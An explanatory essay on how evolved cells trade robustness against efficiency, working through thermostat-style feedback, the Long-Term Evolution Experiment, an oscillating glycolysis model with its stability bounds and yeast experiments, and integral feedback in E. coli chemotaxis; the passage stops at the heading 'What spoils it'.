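# Robustness and efficiency in evolved biological regulation

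## What do robustness and efficiency mean for a living cell?

Biological regulation is a cell's control of its own chemistry. Temperatures shift, food runs out, and the cell's own parts vary in number from hour to hour, yet most cells keep growing. Robustness is how little a specified function changes under a specified disturbance of this kind. Efficiency is how little protein or energy the function uses, or how little it slows growth. The two often conflict, so biologists and control engineers have studied how much of one a cell must give up to get more of the other, and whether natural selection produces good compromises. Much of the evidence comes from two microbes that grow easily in the laboratory, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) and baker's yeast.

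Robustness and efficiency mean little unless we specify what they apply to. Robustness always relates a function to a kind of variation, which the review *Cell biology* (2007) expresses as "function X is robust to variations in Y". Khammash's *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (2016) adds that a system can be robust in some respects and fragile in others, and that good designs keep the fragility where disturbances are rare.

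### Genes, enzymes and ATP

A gene is a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for making a protein. To use it, the cell copies the gene into a short-lived molecule, RNA, and ribosomes (large molecular machines) use the RNA to build the protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Many are enzymes, each of which speeds up a particular chemical reaction without being changed by it.

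Much of this work needs energy, which cells carry in a small molecule called ATP. Splitting ATP drives other reactions, and breaking down food rebuilds it. In glycolysis, the first stage of sugar breakdown, a cell uses two ATP for each molecule of glucose and makes four. Making proteins uses ATP. It also occupies ribosomes that could be making other proteins, so a cell that overproduces one enzyme tends to grow more slowly.

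Cells therefore adjust how much of each protein they make, a process called gene regulation. They usually do this with transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA near a gene and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies it into RNA. Some transcription factors repress their own gene, which biologists call negative autoregulation. Cells can respond faster by regulating enzymes they have already made. For example, ATP slows an early enzyme of glycolysis, so a cell with plenty of ATP makes less ATP.

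### Feedback, feedforward and gain

A heated house is the easiest way to learn the vocabulary of control. Suppose the heating should keep the house at 20 °C, the set point. The house loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside, and the boiler supplies a steady 2,000 watts. When it is 10 °C outside, the house stays at 20 °C. If the outside temperature then drops to 0 °C, that drop is a disturbance, and the house cools to 10 °C unless someone adjusts the boiler.

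Feedback acts on a measured result. A thermostat that adds 1,800 watts for each degree below the set point has a gain of 1,800 watts per degree. With this thermostat, the room settles at 19 °C, where heating and heat loss are both 3,800 watts, so the temperature falls by one degree instead of ten. Khammash gives the general rule that feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by 1/(1 + L), where L is the loop gain, the amplification of a signal in one trip around the loop. Here, the 1,800 watts added for each degree of error are enough to warm the house by nine degrees, so L is 9 and a tenth of the disturbance remains.

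Feedback in proportion to the error can never quite remove it, because the extra heat would vanish along with the error. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a control textbook, gives the standard remedy, integral feedback. The controller adds up the error over time and keeps raising the heat as long as any error is left, so it can settle only at the set point. The *Introduction* also lists drawbacks of feedback, including instability and sensor noise leaking into the system. For example, if the radiators take half an hour to warm up and the gain is high, the room will swing between too hot and too cold.

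Feedforward responds to a measured disturbance before the result changes. A heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer, adding 200 watts for every degree of cooling outside, would hold the room at exactly 20 °C if the house loses 200 watts per degree. If the installer enters 150 by mistake, the room drops to 17.5 °C. The same proportional error in the thermostat's gain lowers the room only from 19.0 to 18.7 °C. The outdoor thermometer also can't detect an open window. IEEE's *Feedforward systems* explains that feedforward is only as good as its model or its measurement. *The engineering principles of combining a transcriptional incoherent feedforward loop with negative feedback* (Reeves, 2019) notes that engineers tune feedforward finely and typically install it only alongside negative feedback.

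A gene that represses itself works much like the thermostat. Let *a* be the rate at which the unrepressed gene yields protein, *c* the rate at which protein disappears, and *p* the protein's level. Without feedback, *p* = *a*/*c*, so a 10 per cent increase in *a* raises *p* by 10 per cent. If *n* copies of the protein join to repress the gene, production falls to roughly *a*/(*b*·*p*ⁿ), where *b* measures how tightly the copies bind to one another and to the DNA. Setting production equal to loss gives *p* = (*a*/*bc*)^(1/(*n*+1)). The same 10 per cent change in *a* now changes *p* by only about 10/(*n*+1) per cent. With typical values, Khammash finds that a 1 per cent change in the expression rate shifts the protein level by 1 per cent without feedback and by 0.22 per cent with it.

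But the circuit has a new weakness, because a one per cent change in *n* shifts the level by about 2 per cent. Khammash considers this a good trade-off, since *n* depends on how the protein's copies fit together and should hardly vary during a cell's life. In *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched a range of parameter values for the same kind of circuit and found none that minimised its sensitivity to both *n* and feedback strength at once. The best settings formed a Pareto front, a set of designs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

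Both of those objectives are kinds of robustness. Efficiency becomes relevant when one of the objectives is to limit the resources or machinery a system needs. In *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) call a glycolysis circuit robust if its ATP level shows little lasting error and little oscillation, and efficient if the cell can run it with a small number of simple enzymes.

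### Evolution in a flask

When a cell divides, it copies its DNA and occasionally makes a mistake, called a mutation. Most mutations are harmful or have no noticeable effect. A few let the cell multiply faster, so its descendants make up a growing share of the population. This is the simplest form of natural selection. Chance also changes these shares, a process called genetic drift. Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies relative to its competitors in a specified environment.

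In a serial-dilution experiment, researchers let microbes grow until the food runs out, move a small fraction of them into fresh medium, and repeat. The best-known case is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), which the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 flasks of *E. coli*. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), someone transfers 1 per cent of each population into fresh glucose medium every day, and at intervals the laboratory freezes samples, which it can later revive and compare with their descendants. The populations had reached 82,000 generations when the experiment resumed at Michigan State in September 2025, according to the LTEE's *Return of the coli* (2025).

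The dilution sets the number of generations. If one cell in 100 survives the transfer, the survivors must multiply 100-fold to refill the flask, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution in microbial populations*, put the full flask at about 500 million cells, so about 5 million begin each day. They also use an estimate of 1.7 beneficial mutations per million new cells. At that rate, roughly 800 improved mutants arise per flask per day, and most are discarded at the next transfer.

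A harsher dilution discards more beneficial mutants but gives the survivors more generations to outcompete the other cells. Izutsu and colleagues kept 48 populations for 150 days at dilutions of 2-, 8-, 100- and 1,000-fold, which allow 1, 3, 6.6 and 10 generations a day. An earlier model, which assumed that beneficial mutations were rare, had predicted that fitness would rise fastest at about 8-fold. In the experiment, where such mutations were common, fitness rose more at 100- and 1,000-fold than at 8-fold. The 2-fold treatment selected for something different, so the transfer schedule has to count as part of the environment, along with the sugar and the temperature.

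Researchers measure fitness by growing two types in one flask and counting both at the start and after a day. A neutral genetic marker gives the two types red and white colonies, so they are easy to count. Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, define relative fitness as the logarithm of one type's growth divided by the logarithm of the other's. If an evolved strain multiplies 150-fold while its ancestor multiplies 50-fold, its fitness is ln 150 / ln 50, or about 1.28. In the population Wiser and Lenski followed, fitness rose from 1 to about 1.8 over 50,000 generations.

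Such a competition also captures the lag, the delay between each transfer and the start of growth, which a measurement of maximum growth rate would miss. Michigan State University reports that the ancestor's lag was about an hour, whereas its descendants start growing at once. Since the ancestor doubles about once an hour, losing the lag is equivalent to roughly one extra doubling each day.

### Hedged designs and narrow optima

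A narrowly tuned optimum is a design that maximises fitness in one environment and does worse when the environment changes. A hedged design gives up some fitness in the present environment to do better across the environments that may follow. Whether a design counts as hedged or optimal depends on the time span considered. The invented numbers below are the doublings per day of three types of cell on mild and hot days.

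| Design | Mild day | Hot day | Average if 1 day in 10 is hot | Average if 1 day in 2 is hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to mild days | 6 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Ready for both | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Tuned to hot days | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

On a mild day the middle design is a hedge, since it completes one fewer doubling than the best type. But doublings add up from day to day, so the type with the highest daily average prevails in the long run. When half the days are hot, that type is the middle design, which makes it the optimum for that mixture. Banga and Sager (2024) similarly write in *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* that a robust system may look inefficient in the short term and still be optimal for long-term survival.

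There are two problems. First, selection acts on present growth. In an unbroken run of 20 mild days, the mild-day specialist would increase about a million-fold (2²⁰) relative to the middle design, so a hedge may die out before it becomes useful. Second, the middle design is best for any share of hot days between a quarter and three quarters. A biologist who can choose the mixture of days afterwards can make a great many designs look optimal. Banga and Sager report that the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected similarly to constraints that theorists add after the fact to rescue an optimality model. Measuring how often each environment occurs avoids this second problem.

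### Obeying a limit, lying near it, and getting there by selection

In control theory, hard limits are bounds that follow from a system's basic structure and hold for every controller in a stated class. Perhaps the most famous is the sensitivity integral, under which feedback that damps some disturbances must amplify others. Khammash illustrates hard limits with the X-29, an experimental aeroplane with forward-swept wings that was unstable without computer control. Design teams from several companies looked for a controller that met the required safety margins, and none succeeded. The airframe limited the margins a controller could achieve, and only a different airframe could have raised that limit.

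Every controller those teams tried obeyed the limit, including the poorly designed ones, and the same is true of circuits in cells. We can show that a circuit obeys a limit by using a theorem and checking that the circuit meets its assumptions, but we learn nothing from this about how good the circuit is.

To tell whether a circuit lies close to its limit, researchers have to estimate its parameters in living cells, calculate the bound for those values, and express the circuit's performance in the same units. It also helps to know how alternative circuits would perform, because being close to the limit is unremarkable if a randomly wired circuit would come just as close. Such estimates are scarce. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it remains mostly unknown whether feedback brings the trade-offs familiar from engineering into biological systems.

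The claim that selection put a circuit near its limit is about history and needs separate evidence, because useful features can arise as by-products. The origin of robustness to mutation, for example, is still disputed. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* gives three possible explanations: selection favoured the robustness directly, it arose as a by-product of selection for coping with varied surroundings, or complex networks simply have it. The paper tested the second explanation on computer models of the metabolism of hundreds of bacterial strains, asking whether strains that can live on more foods also withstand more gene losses, and concluded that environmental flexibility does not explain the robustness. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes the first explanation, direct selection, as highly contested. In a network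 where most proteins have few partners, losing one at random will often do little damage, regardless of what selection has favoured.

Negative autoregulation is far more common in *E. coli* than in a random network, Khammash notes. Roughly 40 per cent of the bacterium's known transcription factors regulate themselves, from which *Mammalian synthetic gene circuits for biopharmaceutical development & manufacture* infers an evolutionary advantage. This is fair evidence against pure chance, but it depends on the random network assumed for comparison. It also doesn't show whether the advantage is steadier protein levels, quicker responses or something else.

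Researchers can go further with experiments. They can build variants of a circuit and compete them in the environment where the circuit evolved, or shift a trait from its natural value and test whether replicate populations evolve back to it. Banga and Sager describe a standard that fits such work, which is to state the conditions under which selection should maximise something and then show that those conditions held while the trait evolved.

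Chandra and colleagues' work on glycolysis shows how easily the claims are confused. They proved bounds that hold for any stabilising linear controller acting from ATP on the first enzyme, and they checked some qualitative predictions in yeast cells. They concluded that evolution had produced a control structure "finely tuned to effectively manage these trade-offs". That may well be right, but they did not compare fitnesses, and they list altering the feedbacks through enzyme mutations as an experiment still to be done.

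## Why can the breakdown of sugar oscillate?

Glycolysis uses ATP before it makes any. Its early enzymes move phosphate from ATP onto the sugar, which traps the sugar inside the cell and prepares it for splitting, and its later enzymes produce ATP. This makes glycolysis autocatalytic, meaning that it needs its own product as an input. In an earlier conference paper, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle compared it to a power plant whose machinery runs on the electricity it generates. When demand rises, such a plant has to use more of its own power before it can deliver more.

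Yeast glycolysis can also oscillate. The levels of its intermediate products rise and fall about once a minute while conditions outside the cell stay constant. Grüning, Agostini and colleagues (2025), in *The return of metabolism*, list similar rhythms in pancreatic, heart and cancer cells. Biologists have argued for decades over whether the rhythm benefits the cell. Chandra and colleagues suggested that it might appear even if it doesn't, because a cell that uses few resources to make the enzymes that hold its ATP level steady ends up close to oscillating.

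### Two quantities and five numbers

The model follows only two quantities, the ATP level *y* and the pooled level *x* of the intermediates between the early and late steps. One reaction, catalyzed by the enzyme phosphofructokinase (PFK), stands for the early steps and uses *q* molecules of ATP for each unit of intermediate. A second reaction stands for the late steps, which end with the enzyme pyruvate kinase (PK), and makes *q* + 1 molecules of ATP from each unit, for a net gain of one. Real glycolysis uses two ATP and makes four, and halving those numbers gives *q* = 1.

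ATP acts on PFK in two opposite ways. It is an ingredient of the reaction, so more ATP speeds PFK up, and the exponent *a* measures how strongly. At high levels ATP also inhibits PFK, with strength *h*. (AMP, the molecule left when ATP has lost two phosphates, activates PFK. AMP is scarce when ATP is plentiful, so the model counts its effect as part of *h*.) ATP inhibits PK too, with strength *g*, which most earlier models left out. Finally, *k* is the speed at which intermediates turn into ATP. With *d* for a change in the cell's demand for ATP, the equations are:

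PFK rate = 2*y*ᵃ/(1 + *y*²ʰ)

PK rate = 2*kx*/(1 + *y*²ᵍ)

d*x*/d*t* = PFK rate − PK rate

d*y*/d*t* = −*q* × PFK rate + (*q* + 1) × PK rate − (1 + *d*)

In these units, the normal ATP level and the normal demand both equal 1. At these values, both reactions run at rate 1 and nothing changes.

Efficiency here means needing fewer or simpler enzymes. A larger *k* requires more enzyme molecules or better ones. A larger *h* or *g* requires more elaborate enzymes, which bind ATP very tightly or at several sites together. The model can show that a steadier ATP level requires more enzymes or more elaborate ones, but not how much growth the cell loses by making them.

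### How strong can the inhibition be?

Suppose demand rises by a small amount *d* and stays there. Near the normal state, a small change Δ*y* in ATP changes the PFK rate by (*a* − *h*)Δ*y*, so if *h* is larger than *a*, a drop in ATP speeds PFK up. Once the system has settled, both reactions run at the same rate and each turn of the pathway yields one ATP, so that rate must have risen by *d*. Setting (*a* − *h*)Δ*y* = *d* gives a lasting error of 1/(*h* − *a*) for each unit of extra demand. If *h* − *a* is 2, a 10 per cent rise in demand lowers ATP by about 5 per cent.

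Like the thermostat, this control responds in proportion to the error, so some error always remains. Removing it would take integral feedback. A cell could shrink the error by raising *h*, but the pathway has to use ATP before it can make more. When ATP falls and PFK speeds up, PFK first uses even more ATP. ATP production rises only after the extra intermediates have passed through the late steps. If the inhibition is strong, PFK speeds up too much in response to the temporary loss, ATP surges, and the surge then inhibits PFK too much.

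To find where these swings stop dying away, we write the equations for small deviations:

dΔ*x*/d*t* = −*k*Δ*x* + (*a* + *g* − *h*)Δ*y*

dΔ*y*/d*t* = (*q* + 1)*k*Δ*x* + [*q*(*h* − *a*) − *g*(*q* + 1)]Δ*y* − *d*

Two linear equations of this kind are stable if the determinant of their four coefficients is positive and the two coefficients on the diagonal have a negative sum. The determinant works out as *k*(*h* − *a*), so *h* must exceed *a*. The sum is −*k* + *q*(*h* − *a*) − *g*(*q* + 1). Together the two requirements give

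0 < *h* − *a* < (*k* + *g*(1 + *q*))/*q*.

Below the lower limit, a small error in ATP grows without oscillating. At the upper limit, the pathway begins to oscillate steadily. The upper limit exists because of the term *q*(*h* − *a*), which comes entirely from the ATP investment. If *q* were 0, this limit would disappear and *h* could be as large as the enzyme allowed.

Take *q* = *a* = 1, *k* = 3 and *g* = 0. Raising *h* from 2 to 3 to 4 cuts the lasting error from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, but *h* = 4 is the edge of oscillation. If ATP also inhibits PK with *g* = 1, the edge is at *h* = 6, where the error is 1/5. In general, avoiding oscillation requires an error above *q*/(*k* + *g*(1 + *q*)), so a cell can lower this limit by raising *k* or *g*, but either change burdens the cell.

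### The water bed

That limit applies only if the strength of inhibition is a fixed number *h*. Real enzymes could in principle respond to ATP in more complicated ways, for example with a delay or according to how fast the ATP level is changing. Chandra and colleagues therefore looked for bounds that would hold however complicated the response was.

Their main tool is the sensitivity function, *S*. When demand rises and falls at a steady frequency ω, the size of *S* at that frequency is the resulting swing in ATP divided by the swing in the same equations with *h* = 0, which removes the control of PFK. The control damps the disturbance if this ratio is below 1 and amplifies it if the ratio is above 1. The thermostat's factor of 1/(1 + L) was the same ratio for a lasting disturbance, whose frequency is zero.

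The sensitivity integral, also called Bode's integral, limits how *S* can vary. It adds up the logarithm of the size of *S* over all frequencies, and the total can't be negative. Damping counts as negative and amplification as positive, so damping at some frequencies requires at least as much amplification at others. Engineers compare this to a water bed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another. On its own the rule is fairly mild, because a controller could spread the amplification thinly over a vast range of high frequencies.

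Autocatalysis limits that freedom, and two rates determine how much. The first, *p*, is the rate at which a small error in ATP would grow if nothing inhibited PFK. It is the positive solution of *s*² + [*k* + *g* + *q*(*a* + *g*)]*s* − *ka* = 0, which is about 0.65 in the example. The second is *z* = *k*/*q*, where *k* measures how quickly the pathway returns ATP and *q* how much it first consumes. It is 3 in the example. If PFK's activity grew exponentially at the rate *z*, the extra ATP consumed would cancel the extra ATP produced, and the ATP level would not respond. PFK therefore has little useful influence over ATP on time scales much shorter than 1/*z*.

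*S* equals 1 at the rate *z*, where the control has no effect, and 0 at the rate *p*, where the control must cancel the runaway growth completely. These two facts imply a stricter version of the integral. If each frequency ω has the weight *z*/(*z*² + ω²), which puts half of the total weight below *z*, then the weighted average of ln|*S*| is at least ln|(*z* + *p*)/(*z* − *p*)|. The maximum of ln|*S*| can't be lower than its average, so |*S*| must reach at least |(*z* + *p*)/(*z* − *p*)| at some frequency.

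In the example, this lowest possible peak is (3 + 0.65)/(3 − 0.65), or about 1.55. With *g* = 1, *p* falls to 0.46 and the bound to about 1.37. The table compares these bounds with the model's peaks at fixed values of *h*, calculated from the formula for *S*.

| Strength of PFK inhibition, *h* | Lasting error | Peak of *S* if *g* = 0 | Peak of *S* if *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
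| 3 | 1/2 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1/3 | edge of oscillation | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1/5 | oscillates | edge of oscillation |
| Lowest peak for any controller in the class | – | 1.55 | 1.37 |

The second column improves as the third and fourth get worse, which is the water bed effect. At *h* = 3 with *g* = 0, the peak is more than three times the minimum, but that doesn't make the design poor. A controller could reach the minimum of 1.55 only by amplifying disturbances of every frequency by 1.55, including lasting ones, which wouldn't benefit any cell.

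The average doesn't measure quality either. Every fixed *h* that keeps the model stable meets the weighted bound exactly, because changing *h* only moves the amplification from some frequencies to others. This equality therefore doesn't show that selection tuned *h*, although the earlier conference paper concluded from it that "Evolution has apparently fine-tuned the system". Evidence of tuning would have to come from comparing which frequencies the cell amplifies with the demands it actually faces.

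### What the bounds assume, and how enzymes get round them

The bounds apply to any linear, causal controller that measures ATP, acts on PFK and keeps the pathway stable. A linear controller responds in proportion to the disturbance, which is a fair approximation only for small disturbances. A causal controller reacts only to present and past ATP levels, so a cell that could predict demand might do better. The model also treats demand as independent of the ATP level. If the rest of the cell used less ATP when it ran short, *p* would change and control would become easier, though *z* would stay the same.

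Inhibiting PK helps because it creates a reserve of intermediates. When ATP falls, PK speeds up at once and turns them into ATP, without first using more ATP. The benefit is largest when the late enzymes are scarce. At *k* = 0.2, the lowest possible peak is 6.7 without this inhibition and 1.9 with *g* = 1.

It also protects the cell against variation in its own enzyme numbers. With *q* = *a* = 1, the pathway is stable for every positive *k* as long as 0 < *h* − 1 ≤ 2*g*. A cell with *g* = 1 and *h* = 3 could lose most of its late enzymes and still not oscillate. Chandra and colleagues report that most estimates of *h* and *g* are consistent with this range, and they infer that evolution traded a simpler enzyme for the freedom to vary *k*. I put more weight on the estimates' agreement with this range than on the equality, since an arbitrary pair of values could easily fall outside it.

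Sensing the intermediates relaxes the limits further, because their level indicates how much ATP will soon be produced. Chandra (2013), in *Limits and Tradeoffs in the Control of Autocatalytic Systems*, considers two cases. In the first, the intermediates inhibit PFK with strength *f*. Setting *f* = 1 in the example with *g* = 0 raises the threshold for oscillation from *h* = 4 to *h* = 7 and lowers the minimum peak from 1.55 to 1.31. But the smallest lasting error is still 1/3, because higher demand requires a higher level of intermediates, which now inhibit PFK.

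In the second case the intermediates activate PK, which has the same effect as raising *k*. Doubling *k* from 3 to 6 would halve the smallest lasting error to 1/6. The enzyme can only work so fast, which limits this improvement too. Biochemists think that one real intermediate, fructose 1,6-bisphosphate, both inhibits PFK and activates PK. The conference paper adds that feedback from both *x* and ATP to PFK could remove the obstacle at *z* entirely, but PFK would have to be a much more complicated enzyme.

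### Yeast cells on their own

According to the theory, the pathway should oscillate most when *k* is low. Chandra and colleagues tried to create that condition in baker's yeast by growing it on ethanol, which makes it produce less of some glycolytic enzymes. Fluorescent tags on two enzymes that act between PFK and PK were on average 17 and 29 per cent dimmer in ethanol-grown cells than in glucose-grown cells. One of the two also varied more from cell to cell.

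Chandra then switched the ethanol-grown cells to glucose and cyanide. Cyanide blocks respiration, so the cells have to rely on glycolysis. Every three seconds, a camera recorded the natural glow of NADH, a molecule that glycolysis produces. In some cells, the glow fluctuated for a while before settling, with a period close to the 36 seconds that others had measured in dense yeast suspensions. About 30 per cent of the cells that had also starved beforehand showed fluctuations. Glucose-grown cells showed none when given cyanide, and no isolated cell oscillated steadily, even after heat shock or a shortage of amino acids.

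This agrees with the model, in which a low *k* gives swings that take longer to die away. But the ethanol-grown cells were also exposed to glucose suddenly, while the glucose-grown cells had had it all along, and this could account for some of the difference.

Extracts from broken-up cells give more support. In a stirred tank with a constant inflow of yeast extract and glucose, glycolysis oscillates at intermediate flow rates and is steady at low and high ones. Chandra reproduced this pattern with *k* = 0.2 to represent the diluted enzymes. Grüning and colleagues note that the period in extracts can be ten times longer than in intact cells, which they relate to the lower protein concentration. In the model, too, slower enzymes give a slower rhythm, since the frequency at the edge of oscillation is √(*k*(*h* − *a*)).

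Chandra and colleagues took the lack of steady oscillation in their isolated cells as a sign that the intact cell is "rather robust", a conclusion that soon needed revision. Gustavsson, Van Niekerk and colleagues (2012), in *Sustained glycolytic oscillations in individual isolated yeast cells*, used a focused laser beam to position single cells in a small flow chamber and saw steady oscillations, in about 40 per cent of the cells according to Chandra's thesis. Weber, Prokazov and colleagues (2012), in *Desynchronisation of Glycolytic Oscillations in Yeast Cell Populations*, reported that individual cells of a related yeast oscillate even at very low densities.

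The thesis suggests that Chandra saw nothing of the kind because the liquid was flowing too fast. But in *Glycolytic oscillations in individual yeast cells*, Gustavsson (2015) found that the concentrations of glucose and cyanide determined whether cells oscillated, not the flow rate. The cells' history may matter more. Chandra's yeast had grown on ethanol overnight, whereas Grüning and colleagues write that to get sustained oscillations in intact cells, researchers must collect yeast just as it switches from glucose to ethanol and then starve it.

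Cyanide is not essential either. In *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions*, Dodd and Kralj (2017) tracked the acidity inside single yeast cells, which rises and falls together with NADH. They let the yeast settle in a closed tube, placed it under a soft gel and added glucose. Up to 91 per cent of the cells oscillated without any poison. Cells from the same batch rarely or never oscillated in a drop of liquid, and the same was true of cells taken straight from steady growth.

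So intact yeast cells can oscillate in conditions that could plausibly occur in nature. This is consistent with the bounds, since the model allows oscillation whenever *h* is too high or *k* too low. Gustavsson's thesis also supports the model's choice of mechanism, because the regulation of PFK by AMP and ATP was enough to describe when isolated cells began to oscillate.

Other work casts doubt on whether such a small model includes everything important. In *Yeast glycolytic oscillations that are not controlled by a single oscillophore*, Reijenga, Van Megen and colleagues (2005) calculated how much each enzyme contributes to instability in a more realistic model. The contributions were spread over several steps, mainly glucose transport, ATP use and an enzyme that acts after PK. The two-variable model leaves out glucose transport and the enzyme after PK.

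In *Robustness of glycolysis in yeast to internal and external noise* (2011), Gehrmann, Gläßer and colleagues use a model with 22 substances to show how both findings can be right. When they varied how close each enzyme was to full capacity while keeping all concentrations fixed, PFK had the strongest effect on oscillation. When they instead made small random changes to each simulated cell's reaction constants, many steps mattered about equally, because several of those constants affect how close PFK is to full capacity.

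### A side effect or a way to save energy?

Several older papers proposed that oscillation makes glycolysis more efficient by wasting less free energy (energy available to do work) and maintaining a higher average ratio of ATP to its spent form, ADP. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* still lists the higher ratio as an advantage shown by earlier studies. Others called oscillation a frozen accident, a harmless or even harmful leftover that evolution never removed. There is some evidence of harm in heart cells, where glycolytic oscillations set off oscillating electrical currents and may contribute to irregular heartbeats.

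Chandra and colleagues think oscillation is "a necessary consequence of autocatalysis and hard trade-offs", rather than an accident or something useful in itself. "Necessary" is too strong, because they also say that a cell can avoid oscillation by giving something up. In the table, lowering *h* from 4 to 3 is enough. A cell can't avoid the trade-off, but it can operate nearer to or further from the point where oscillation starts.

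Gehrmann and colleagues independently concluded that the oscillations are a side effect. In their model, doubling the demand for ATP lowered its average level by only 5 per cent because of strong feedback, which also caused the oscillations. The oscillations appeared when ATP was plentiful and sugar moved slowly through the pathway. This fits poorly with the energy-saving proposals, since a cell presumably gains least from saving energy when it has plenty.

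The experiments support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Dodd and Kralj saw oscillations only around changes in metabolism, so any saving would be limited to those periods. Cells that oscillated for longer also tended to produce their first bud later (correlation 0.61), and budding is how yeast reproduces. We can't conclude that oscillation slows growth, because the oscillating cells already had a lower voltage across their mitochondrial membranes than the others before the glucose arrived. But we wouldn't expect this correlation if oscillation provided a valuable saving.

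Even if the oscillations are a side effect, they could have acquired a use. Dodd and Kralj suggest that they might slow glycolysis while the cell restarts it. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that they could signal to neighbouring cells that energy is plentiful. *Entrainment of heterogeneous glycolytic oscillations in single cells* (Gustavsson, Adiels and colleagues, 2015) found that removing cyanide at regular intervals brings isolated cells into step, probably because this mimics a substance that yeast cells release. The experiment didn't test whether cells benefit from following a shared rhythm. I think the side-effect account explains well why oscillation is possible, and the case for any benefit is still weak.

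### When glycolysis fails to start

The bounds above concern small disturbances to a pathway that is already running, but a starved cell that suddenly receives glucose faces a very large one. Van Heerden, Wortel and colleagues (2014), in *Lost in transition*, found that yeast glycolysis can then end up in either of two stable states, the normal one or one in which the early steps outpace the late ones, fructose 1,6-bisphosphate piles up, ATP and free phosphate stay low, and the cell stops growing. When the normal steady state of the two-variable model is stable, any second steady state is unstable, so the model has no equivalent of this stable failed state.

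Yeast reduces the risk with an apparently wasteful cycle. *Fatal attraction in glycolysis* (2014), a summary of the same work, reports that cells briefly divert up to 28 per cent of the incoming glucose into making trehalose, another sugar, and then break the trehalose down again. The cycle burns ATP and releases phosphate. This slows the early steps and speeds up the late ones until the two are in balance.

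Only about one in 1,000 mutant cells without the cycle starts up properly, and these survivors have no special genes. In simulations of more than a million mutants with slightly different starting concentrations and enzyme levels, about the same fraction succeeded, so ordinary differences between cells could explain which ones survive.

Even among normal cells, 7 per cent fail. The researchers identified them by their internal acidity, which a cell short of ATP can't control. They suggest that this failure rate is a compromise. A cell that always ran the trehalose cycle at full strength would start more safely, but it could process less sugar and would get less ATP from it. A population might do better to lose 7 per cent of its cells each time glucose suddenly arrives than to keep the cycle at full strength in every cell. The researchers call this speculation. One could test it by growing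 normal yeast in competition with a strain whose cycle is permanently active, and varying how often the glucose runs out and returns.

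## How do swimming bacteria adapt exactly with inexact parts?

In the glycolysis model, a lasting rise in demand leaves a lasting error in the ATP level, because the enzymes respond in proportion to the error. The circuit that steers swimming *E. coli* leaves almost no error, even though the numbers of its proteins vary a lot from cell to cell. Biologists call this steering chemotaxis. It takes the bacterium towards attractants, such as some nutrients, and away from repellents. When the attractant level changes and stays changed, the circuit's output soon returns to where it was, and biologists call that return adaptation. (In this sense the word has nothing to do with evolution.)

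### Runs, tumbles and methyl groups

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. According to the Biocircuits textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the cell runs roughly straight for about a second while their motors turn counter-clockwise. When a few motors switch to clockwise, the bundle of filaments comes apart, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a random new direction.

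Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that a bacterium is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends before random rotation turns it round, so it compares concentrations over time. If the attractant level has been rising, the cell tumbles less often. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards higher concentrations.

The signal starts at receptors in the cell membrane, each in a complex with an enzyme called CheA. Active complexes attach phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which binds to the motors and causes tumbles. Attractant makes the complexes less active, so tumbling drops almost at once. If nothing else happened, a cell in a rich medium would stop tumbling and could not respond to any further increase in attractant.

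Two slower enzymes prevent this. CheR attaches methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes the tags. After a rise in attractant, the receptors gain methyl groups over several minutes until the cell tumbles at its old rate again. This works over a 100,000-fold range of attractant concentrations.

### Why the activity returns exactly

The receptors have to gain just the right number of methyl groups for each attractant level. Early models achieved this by choosing matching reaction rates. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, Barkai and Leibler (1997) found a model that doesn't require matching rates, in which CheR works at a constant rate and CheB acts only on active receptors.

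Let *m* be the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and *A* the fraction of receptors that are active. In the simplest version, CheR adds methyl groups at the rate V_R and CheB removes them at the rate V_B·*A*:

d*m*/d*t* = V_R − V_B·*A*

At steady state the two rates are equal, so *A* = V_R/V_B. The attractant level does not appear in this formula. Suppose V_R is 1 and V_B is 4, so a quarter of the receptors are active. A dose of attractant cuts the active fraction to an eighth. CheB now removes methyl groups at a rate of 0.5, while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. The receptors gain methyl groups and become more active until the active fraction is a quarter again.

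This is integral feedback. If we write *A*₀ for V_R/V_B, the equation becomes d*m*/d*t* = −V_B(*A* − *A*₀), and adding up the changes over time gives

*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) − V_B ∫(*A* − *A*₀) d*t*.

The methyl groups therefore store the accumulated error, as the thermostat's controller did when it kept raising the heat. If a cell makes twice as much CheR, V_R is 2 and the set point moves to one half, but the activity still returns to exactly one half after a dose of attractant.

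Activity returns exactly to its earlier level only if the attractant level is constant. While a cell climbs a gradient, the attractant level keeps rising, and the number of methyl groups has to rise with it. If *m* has to grow at the rate *s* to keep pace, then *A* stays at (V_R − *s*)/V_B. With *s* = 0.2 in the example, the active fraction is 0.20 instead of 0.25, so the cell tumbles less. The circuit removes the effect of the background level but leaves an error proportional to the rate of change, which the cell needs to steer. In Barkai and Leibler's full model, a change in receptor occupancy of less than 1 per cent per second makes the cell drift by about a micrometre per second.

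### What spoils it

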